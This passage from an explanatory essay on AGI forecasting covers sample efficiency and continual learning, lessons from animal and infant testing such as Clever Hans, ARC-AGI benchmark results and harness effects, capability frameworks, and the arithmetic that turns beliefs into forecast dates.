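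The experiments on copying by children and chimpanzees favor Patel on this last point. Sutton's stronger point is that experience has lasting effects on a squirrel but not on an LLM in use. Patel came to expect that LLMs will reach AGI first and then build successors that learn as Sutton wants, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast.

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and helped develop the methods he now criticizes. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, but with even more practice. That could explain why a model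 that excels on hard tests may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

Sutskever considered whether evolution could explain the human advantage in learning. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and evolution may explain much of this because vision and movement are such old abilities. But it can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, which people also learn quickly. He inferred that "people might have just better machine learning, period." He also doubted that training models at a hundred times the present scale would transform everything.

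The inference is weaker than it looks. Mathematics is new, but it may rely on much older abilities, such as judging quantities and relating objects in space. Students also learn from courses that teachers have refined for centuries, which explains some of their efficiency. People took thousands of years to invent calculus, which a good student can now learn in months.

### What children start with and take in

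The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning*, a 2019 article in *Nature Communications*, that evolution has already done much of the training, because most animal behavior comes from wiring that genes specify and not from clever learning after birth. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), gives the example of a zebra that can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It couldn't do this so soon if it had to begin with random twitches and learn from the results.

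Evolution can't have given animals fully trained brains, though, because the genome is too small. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record, which makes about 6 billion bits in total. The human brain has about 10^14 synapses, or connections between neurons. Recording which of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons each synapse leads to would take about 37 bits per synapse, or about 4 × 10^15 bits in total.

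Genome: 3 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits

Wiring: 10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The full list would be about 600,000 times as long as the genome, and even at one bit per synapse it would be about 17,000 times as long. Zador concluded that genes must contain compact rules for building a brain, including rules for how it learns. Such rules can still save a learner a lot of experience. For example, a baby that is inclined to watch faces and listen to voices will quickly find the most useful things to learn from.

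Karpathy applies the same idea to machines. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", because developers can't rerun evolution, whose computation Cotra's highest anchor estimates, but can train on the internet. If he is right, comparing pretraining with a childhood is a mistake, because pretraining also has to supply what a newborn already has. The genome's size limits how much this can explain. The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain, whereas pretraining sets every connection in the network, so pretraining must be replacing much of childhood as well. Sutskever likewise told Patel that pretraining is an attempt to fill the roles of both evolution and childhood.

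A count of words also leaves out everything a child sees, touches and does. LeCun has often pointed out how much data enters through the eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If each of the two million nerve fibers from the eyes carries one byte a second, the total is about 10^14 bytes. By this measure, the child has received about as much data as Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens of about four bytes each.

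Social feedback explains better than vision why people learn language from so few words. Adults point at things, follow a child's gaze and respond to what the child is trying to say. Vision can't be the main reason, because most of what a child sees is repetitive and children born blind still learn to speak and reason. The BabyLM results on pictures and teacher models don't rule out either explanation, since captioned photographs and a larger model's grades are poor substitutes for what a child sees and how adults respond.

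After training, an LLM can learn some things very quickly. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, though it was worse in the other direction. Other researchers later found that models doing this task learned mostly from the sample sentences and little from the grammatical explanations.

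This is a fairer comparison with the teenage driver, who also has years of earlier learning to build on. But it doesn't answer Bach, because the ability to learn from a prompt seems to require a lot of text. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models could not reliably learn this way. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times as many words as a child hears by 13.

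Karpathy suggests more broadly that LLMs are a different kind of mind. He calls them ghosts because developers train them to imitate human writing rather than through anything like animal evolution. Ghosts may become more like animals with further training, or they may stay permanently different and still change the world, as airplanes did without flapping their wings. In an October 2025 interview quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy said developers should try to make them somewhat more animal-like. If he is right about ghosts, scoring poorly at learning like a child doesn't rule out their changing the world. It also doesn't follow that they can do everything people can, and they may need to become more like animals to learn on the job.

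### Learning without forgetting

All mammals seem capable of continual learning. Neural networks have trouble with it because they store many pieces of knowledge in the same connections.

The problem appears even in a network with only two connection strengths, *a* and *b*. The network multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. It has learned to output 2 for inputs of 1 and 1, using *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. A developer then trains it only on a new example, in which inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Changing *b* would make no difference, because the second input is zero, so training raises *a* to 3. The network gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one is now 4. Training on both examples together would find settings that satisfy both (*a* = 3 and *b* = −1).

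Training on everything together, though, requires developers to keep the old material and train on it again. Locking important connections, the remedy that Shevlin and colleagues described, works only if the network has other connections free to learn new material. In the example, locking *a* would protect the old answer but make the new one impossible to learn.

The systems of 2026 have several partial solutions.

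| Method | What changes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Putting examples in the prompt | Nothing permanent | The model loses them when the conversation ends |
| Saving notes for later sessions | A text file | Notes can hold only what someone can put into words |
| Updating the model on many users' data | The connection strengths | One user can't teach it anything in particular |
| Retraining on old and new material | The connection strengths | It is slow and expensive |

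The company Cursor uses the third method for the model that suggests code as programmers type. Khurram Javed, who recently founded a company with Sutton to work on continual learning, accepts this as a real but inefficient example of continual learning. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he explained that Cursor has to combine data from many users because an update based on a single example would damage what the model has already learned. He contrasted this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they relearn how over two or three years by watching their feet.

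Notes are more useful than they may sound, because an LLM can read a long file at the start of every session and apply what it finds. A file can record that a client likes short letters or that a certain test always fails on Mondays, but it is much harder to write down how an experienced nurse tells that a patient is getting worse.

Sutton called forgetting "totally curable" and proposed a cure with two parts. The network would learn a separate learning rate for each connection, so that a new example would change a few connections a lot and most of them very little. It would also keep adding new units with random connections and retain the ones that proved useful. He and his colleagues published a version of the second idea, continual backpropagation, in *Nature* in 2024. That work mainly addressed a different problem, networks' gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new after training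 on a long series of tasks. Javed said developers couldn't simply apply the methods to an existing LLM and would have to train a new one from the start. The cure remains only a promising proposal until somebody does this at the scale of a leading model.

### A delay or a higher price

Where experience is plentiful, poor sample efficiency mostly makes AGI more expensive. A developer pays for training once and can then copy the result at almost no cost, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. If 270,000 copies of Qwen3 run at once, its training text amounts to only one childhood's worth of words per copy. Text will run out eventually, as Sutskever points out, but training by reward lets a model generate its own practice wherever a program can check the results. Developers used this method to make models so good at programming and mathematics without first making them learn as efficiently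 as people.

Money can't make up for inefficient learning when experience is scarce. A learner that needs a thousand cases can't master a disease that only ten people have had, or the habits of a company that opened last month. Sutton and Javed think most of life is like this. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is so much more complex than any mind or simulation that no amount of preparation can replace learning on the spot. Sequoia Capital's interviewer, Sonya Huang, answered that several companies had trained driverless cars largely in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulations, and asked why the agent couldn't learn from the world directly. His answer supports the view that continual learning would be cheaper and more widely useful, but the cars show that an inefficient learner can manage a messy task if enough people prepare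 it.

Whether the gap delays AGI depends partly on how many kinds of work fall into the second group. It also depends on the definition of AGI, since a slow learner could meet OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's, which tests such as ARC-AGI try to apply.

If AGI requires human-like learning, its date will depend on a research discovery, which is harder to forecast than spending on computers. Sutskever takes the existence of people as proof that such learning is possible, although he adds that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make it harder to reproduce. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could learn thousands of different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. Someone who thinks AGI only lacks efficient learning therefore has reason to expect it later than current trends suggest, but with very fast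 progress once a machine can learn that way.

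## What tests from animal and infant research show about AI

A machine may pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, or it may have the ability and fail for an unrelated reason. Psychologists who study animals and babies have dealt with both problems for more than a century, because their subjects can't explain how they arrived at an answer.

### Clever Hans and the trouble with scores

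In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for doing sums, telling the time and naming composers by tapping a hoof. Many people suspected a hoax, but Hans could perform even when his trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed one condition at a time. He found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. When von Osten asked the questions, Hans was right 89% of the time if von Osten knew the answer and 6% if he didn't. Hans was watching people's faces for tiny changes and using them to decide when to stop tapping. Pfungst made the same changes himself, even when he tried not to.

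Hans had a real talent for reading people, but his arithmetic scores lacked construct validity, meaning they did not measure the ability they were said to measure. Pfungst's experiments are a good model because he removed a suspected cue without changing the question, so a horse that could add would still have answered correctly.

AI benchmarks can go wrong in similar ways. One common problem is contamination, where the training data contain the test questions. A model that has never seen a question may still adapt the answers to similar ones, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". It may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could also tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia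 patients than others, so knowing the hospital helped on the test but not in diagnosing patients elsewhere.

Exams designed for people pose another problem because they take some abilities for granted. The designers of a medical licensing exam don't need to test whether candidates notice when a patient is in pain or will remember tomorrow what happened today, because they can assume that anyone who knows the drug doses can do both. A model can give the same answers as a person without either ability.

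### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell (2025), in *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, a keynote talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, urged AI researchers to adopt the methods that psychologists have developed for such problems. The written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles:

1. Be aware of the human tendency to see human traits in animals and machines. A monkey that seems to be smiling is terrified.
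2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to rule out other explanations of the behavior.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability survives changes that wouldn't trouble a person.
4. Find out how the subject arrives at its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence, since a subject may have an ability that the test prevents it from showing.
6. Study the errors, and publish negative results.

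Mitchell's longest example of the second principle is a 2007 study in which J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a wooden circle with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper, which suggested that babies prefer those who help others. But in 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When they moved the bounce to the episodes with the hinderer, the infants preferred the hinderer, and when the circle bounced in both, the infants split evenly. Hamlin replied in 2015 that changes to the scenes might have kept the infants from seeing what the circle was trying to do. In 2024 researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more infants and found no significant preference.

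The fifth principle can work in a machine's favor. Babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and the psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers concluded that they do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

These methods are slow, however. The dispute over helpers took 17 years, and infants did not change in that time. AI companies replace their models within months, so by the time researchers have ruled out other explanations for a model's behavior, the model may no longer be in use. A careful experiment on an old model can still show which controls to run on a new one, but it is weak evidence about what the new one can do.

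### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, beat people on three tests of analogy and came close to matching them on a fourth. One test used strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, the same change turns pqrs into pqrt. Such problems might be easy for a model simply because its training data contain the alphabet in order so many times.

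Mitchell and Martha Lewis therefore altered the alphabet. They rearranged letters in some problems and replaced them with symbols such as % and & in others, and they told the solver the new order. If b and u swap places, for example, the alphabet begins a, u, c, d and later runs r, s, t, b, v. The string rstb should then become rstv, because v comes after b. A solver who falls back on the usual alphabet will answer rstc.

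People solved the altered problems about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Webb and his colleagues replied in 2024 that the altered problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which LLMs did badly at the time. GPT-4 could solve the problems when it could write and run code to do the counting. This reply reasonably distinguishes performance from competence, although people solved the problems without running code. The newest model Lewis and Mitchell tested was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, so GPT-4's failures are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

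Mitchell's group later used ConceptARC, a simpler version of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to compare reasons as well as answers. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each ConceptARC puzzle focuses on one basic idea, such as inside and outside. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 solved about a third of the puzzles, while people solved about nine in ten.

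Two years later, the best models were about as accurate as people when they received the grids as text, with a number for each color. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all released in the spring of 2025. The models and the human participants had to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid, and the researchers judged every rule by hand.

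When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Their other rules either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without using the intended idea. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Claude gave a rule much like people's. OpenAI's o3 gave a wrong rule that ignored direction but happened to produce the right grid. Gemini looked for patterns in the numbers that stood for colors, and its grid was wrong. The stated rules seem to reflect how the models worked, because they almost always matched the grids the models produced, even when the grids were wrong.

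The difference is good evidence that accuracy overstated how well these models had grasped the ideas. Some of it may come from the format, since people saw colors and the models read numbers. A rule that fits every example also isn't wrong just because the designer intended a different one, though it may fail on the next puzzle. The models did badly when they worked from images, but some of their failures were less serious than they looked, because the models stated the intended rule and then misjudged the size of the grid. Newer work such as *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) still uses these puzzles to study reasoning models, but the 70% figure describes only the three models from 2025.

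### Machines in animal experiments

In 2019 Matthew Crosby and colleagues launched a competition in a simulated arena called Animal-AI, where an agent sees through a virtual camera and searches for balls that stand for food. They based the competition's 900 tests on experiments with animals. In some, the food rolls behind a wall, and an agent that treats hidden objects as still existing should go around the wall to look for it. Competitors could train their agents in the arena but didn't see the tests beforehand.

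Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared them with 30 of the competition's agents. Both groups were about equally good at simple navigation. The children did much better on tasks that required taking a detour, finding food by elimination or keeping track of something hidden, and both groups did badly at using tools. The results fit Shevlin and colleagues' 2019 conclusion that AI fell far short of animals, but these agents were small networks trained by reward, and none was an LLM.

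In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues connected LLMs to the Animal-AI arena. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released that year, with no special training. The models could do this kind of task, but children outperformed them. Later models have improved at some related tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. However, people have written many guides to Pokémon, and the hidden Animal-AI tests remove that advantage.

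Tests of transitive inference show that even a success can be hard to interpret. An animal sees five objects, A to E, in neighboring pairs, and earns a reward for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then offers B and D together for the first time. Choosing A was always rewarded and choosing E never was, but B and D were each rewarded in one pair and not in another, so the animal can't just choose the one that was always rewarded. Monkeys, pigeons and even paper wasps tend to choose B.

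Animals that choose B over D may have worked out the order, but they could also succeed without reasoning. If an animal gives each object a score and adjusts it a little after every choice, scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for A through E would give the right choice in all four training pairs and also favor B over D. Samuel Lippl, Larry Abbott and colleagues showed in 2024 that standard statistical learning can pass the test in much this way. In a 2019 control experiment by Greg Jensen and colleagues, monkeys learned to choose by list order even when the sizes of the rewards conflicted with it, so they weren't just following the largest rewards.

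In 2025 Sunayana Rane and colleagues used transitive inference as a case study in applying the methods of animal research to LLMs. A model might read that Ann is taller than Bea, Bea than Cal, Cal than Dan and Dan than Eve, then correctly say that Bea is taller than Dan. But it would give the same answer if it chose whichever of the two names appeared first, so a correct answer alone is little evidence of how the model reached it. Shuffling the sentences would remove this cue, just as Pfungst kept questioners from cueing the horse Clever Hans by using ones who didn't know the answer. Invented names would also prevent the model from relying on facts about real people.

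### ARC-AGI and how fast a system learns

Chollet created the original ARC in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he had to prevent earlier practice from helping. Each puzzle follows a different rule, and the solver usually sees only about three examples. The puzzles require no language and no knowledge beyond what children usually acquire before age four, such as simple counting and the fact that objects persist.

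Chollet later founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop to run contests, and the test, now called ARC-AGI, has had three versions.

| Version | What the solver has to do | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find one rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% in 2020 | 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Find and combine several rules in grids of the same kind | 24% in the 2025 contest | 91.25% in the 2026 contest |
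| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn to play an unfamiliar game without instructions | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the set-up |

The program that won the first contest, in 2020, searched through combinations of operations that its designers had written by hand. No system did well on the first version until a preview of o3 reached 87.5%, at an estimated cost of close to $5,000 per puzzle. o3 did better because it reasoned at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that in March 2026 even the latest LLMs did poorly on the first version if they had to answer without such reasoning. Scores on the puzzles therefore reflected a real change in what models could do, which supports the puzzles' construct validity.

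ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people about five minutes, compared with about 30 seconds for earlier ARC puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winning program in the 2025 contest scored 24% and cost 20 cents per puzzle. In 2026, four teams passed the 85% grand-prize threshold, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

By then there were signs that the first two versions no longer measured learning very well. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or colors, but the model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors those numbers stand for in ARC. Gemini 3 had evidently learned a lot about ARC in training. It may not have seen the private puzzles, but a developer can generate millions of similar ones and train a model on them until very little in the real test is new. Chollet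 and colleagues think something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, but they can't say how much it raised scores.

A network with only 7 million connection strengths, tens of thousands of times fewer than a large LLM has, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another, with 76,000, solved 20% of the puzzles after starting from random settings and learning from each puzzle alone. Both networks learned remarkably well from little data, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. But neither can do anything except solve grid puzzles, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 is not evidence of a broad ability.

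ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules, the goal or even which object it controls. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether a program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve two of the games. They also ran a million random moves through each game to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

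The score depends on how many moves a player needs. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the number of moves counts inversely squared:

score for a level = (moves in the human baseline ÷ moves the system makes)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves, a system that makes 20 scores 25% for that level. Blind trial and error therefore lowers the score sharply, but time spent thinking between moves does not affect it.

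The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least some people can solve each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### One model, two scores

LLMs scored very low on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best system in a 2025 preview of the games, an image-processing network that learned by reward, scored 12.58%. In July 2026, the best LLM on the official test was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 7.8%. This surprised OpenAI, because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

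OpenAI's researchers found much of the explanation in the harness that connected the model to the games. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When the researchers kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, as in OpenAI's own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

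GPT-6 Astra, the model that led some executives to say AGI had arrived, showed an even larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on non-public games in two set-ups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the other, a "provider adapter" preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes long histories.

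| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost as well at low effort as at high effort. In the standard set-up, more effort usually helped, probably because the model had to work out again what it had already worked out. That set-up resembles a chess tournament in which players forget everything after each move and must rely on their notes. Good players would do worse, and those who took better notes would have an advantage over those who saw further ahead.

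Each score is useful for a different purpose. The higher score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn a new game, since people also keep their thoughts from one move to the next. Judging this by the standard score would be similar to Piaget's mistake, because his tests of babies depended on memory and coordination as well as the knowledge he was interested in. The standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and it measures how well a model can pass on what it knows in writing, which matters in practice. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games either way. The choice of score can change which model ranks first. For example, Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter but 70.3% without one, at a time when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

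Other changes to the harness can matter as much. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. In July, two unmodified Claude models together scored 99% on the public games this way. That figure is somewhat generous, because Zeng and colleagues had the second model replay games on which the first had scored below 80 and kept the better result. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes success mainly to perception rather than planning. That is plausible, because a model receives each screen as 4,096 numbers, while a person sees shapes at a glance.

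Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This may be the most surprising result, because the foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game. Astra recorded the rules of each game in a compact code of its own and used them to plan, and it rarely wasted a move once it understood a game.

This counts against the claim that LLMs can't learn anything quickly unless they have practiced it. It doesn't settle whether they are sample-efficient, because the score covers only experience within the game, and Astra had already trained on trillions of words before it played. Testing Astra cost about $19,000, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried. What Astra learned also lasted only as long as the harness preserved it.

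A contest entry in December suggests that good notes can help an AI system considerably. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a downloadable model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor. The system recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files, and never trained on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes the result to many small improvements rather than a single idea.

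When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came close to one. The games are small, their rules never change, the same move always has the same effect, and each has a definite end. A new employee's job has none of these features. Astra passed a hard test of learning rules by experiment, but the result doesn't show how well it would learn from people who disagree, or on a project whose goal changes halfway through.

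### Scoring machines by human faculties

No single test covers everything, so some researchers score AI on a list of human abilities. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one such framework in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), and Google DeepMind researchers including Legg proposed another in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026).

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They use a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide this into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

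A total like this is easy to follow over time but, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, can hide a serious gap. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero for long-term storage would score 90%, yet it would remember nothing from the day before. Someone who reads 57% as "more than halfway to AGI" also assumes that the remaining points will take about as much work as the earlier ones.

The DeepMind framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. Researchers would give the same unpublished tasks to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education.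 They would then report the share of people the machine beats on each faculty, without combining the results into a total score.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with a high-school education |
| Result | One percentage, with ten parts | A profile of ten separate scores |
| Attention and social life | No separate areas | Attention and social cognition each have a place |
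| Scores for real models | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None yet, only invented examples |

The DeepMind researchers criticize earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for leaving out parts of human cognition and lacking good comparisons with people. Their framework is better designed and follows several of Mitchell's principles. They call for several kinds of task for each faculty, so that success doesn't depend on one format. But the framework is mostly a plan, and good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which include some of the abilities that deflationists think machines lack.

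The framework also supports one side in the dispute over Astra's two scores, because the researchers recommend testing a whole system, including its tools and other built-in parts. They admit the odd consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when somebody improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. But a forecast of what machines will be able to do depends on the whole system.

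### Moved goalposts and bad tests

People who expect AGI soon often complain that when machines pass a test that was supposed to require intelligence, skeptics then say the test was never any good. The skeptics answer that many of the tests were bad, and that the machines' failures elsewhere prove it.

Both complaints are sometimes right, and Pfungst's example suggests how to tell them apart. He named the cue he thought Hans was using and showed that the horse failed without it. A critic who shows that a model fails when the alphabet changes has done the same kind of work, but one who only says after a success that the model must have used a shortcut has changed the standard. When a control reveals no shortcut, or a newer model passes it, the critic should accept that the machine has more of the ability than before.

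The foundation behind ARC-AGI openly describes the gap it measures as a moving target. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, and replacing a beaten test is consistent with that standard. The first version of ARC-AGI lasted five years, and the third lasted less than six months. But its designers have been wrong about how long the gap would last. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". By November, Astra had surpassed people's efficiency on the designers' own games, and Claude had helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither result changed how a whole field thinks, so they do not fully meet that description, but they make the January judgment look much too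 confident.

One remedy is to fix the test in advance. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, who formerly advised OpenAI on policy, agreed on ten tasks for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027:

- Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists.
- Do the same for a new novel.
- Write lively short biographies without inventing facts.
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
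- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs from a plain description.
- Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
- Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.
- Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
- Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

AGI Society notes that they specified that success at eight or more tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The threshold is sensible, because a machine could fail to write a great book or screenplay and still pass. By December 2026, AI had a strong claim to have done the last task, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence of success at the one about games. The others will be harder to judge, because "Nobel-caliber" and "Pulitzer-caliber" depend on taste, and nobody can show that a long program has no bugs just by running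 it. The autumn proofs may be discoveries of the required quality, but the bet also requires little or no human involvement, and Alpöge guided Claude for months.

The tasks are at least varied, and Marcus can't easily change them now that he has put them in writing. He cited them when he rejected the claim that Astra was AGI. Someone who disagrees with him can therefore argue about the list, which is more productive than arguing about the word "AGI".

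In September, AGI Society compared Astra's results with this list and with many older tests, and concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Other proposals are more practical. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee, and Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs people are paid for. On AutomationBench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI reported, Astra scored 41.4%, far below its results in mathematics.

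The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test for invention, with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Most people find invention difficult too. If the designers can no longer find on-screen puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, then by Chollet's own standard that part of the gap has closed, and the coffee test is a better way to look for what remains.

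## How each view becomes a forecast

Two people can draw very different conclusions from the same test result about when AGI will arrive. Simple arithmetic shows how a belief about cognition leads to a forecast date, and why changing the definition of AGI can move that date by decades.

### From a belief to a date

Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 if developers need no fundamentally new idea, and a 10% chance if they do need one. These numbers are invented. An optimist is 80% sure that no new idea is needed, perhaps because she thinks general ability comes from scale. A skeptic is only 20% sure, perhaps because he thinks machines lack something that evolution gave people. Their forecasts for 2030 are:

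Optimist: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%

Skeptic: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%

To get a date, they need the same figures for later years. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2040 is 90% if no new idea is needed and 40% if one is.

| | No new idea needed | New idea needed | Optimist's forecast | Skeptic's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 70% | 10% | 58% | 22% |
| AGI by 2040 | 90% | 40% | 80% | 50% |

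The skeptic's median date is 2040, and the optimist's is before 2030. A single disagreement accounts for the gap.

New evidence changes the forecast by changing how sure each person is that a new idea is needed. Suppose the skeptic thinks a success like Astra's on the ARC-AGI-3 games was three times as likely if no new idea is needed as if one is. His odds that none is needed rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%, and his forecast for 2030 rises from 22% to 36%. If he thinks the games have little to do with general intelligence, he will consider the success about equally likely either way, and his forecast will hardly change.

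The 10% figure also matters, and it depends less on cognition than on how quickly somebody can find a new idea and make it work. If AI systems could do much of that research, the figure might be 40%. The optimist's forecast would then be 64% and the skeptic's 46%, so the gap would shrink from 36 points to 18 without either changing their mind about what machines lack.

### How the definition moves the date

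People who agree on how likely each capability is can still give different forecasts for AGI, because they define it differently. Suppose two people both think that by 2030 there is a 60% chance of a system that does most office work better than people, a 30% chance that it also learns new skills from as little experience as a person needs, and a 10% chance that it can do a plumber's work as well. If one calls the first system AGI and the other reserves the term for a system that does all three, their forecasts for AGI by 2030 will be 60% and 10%.

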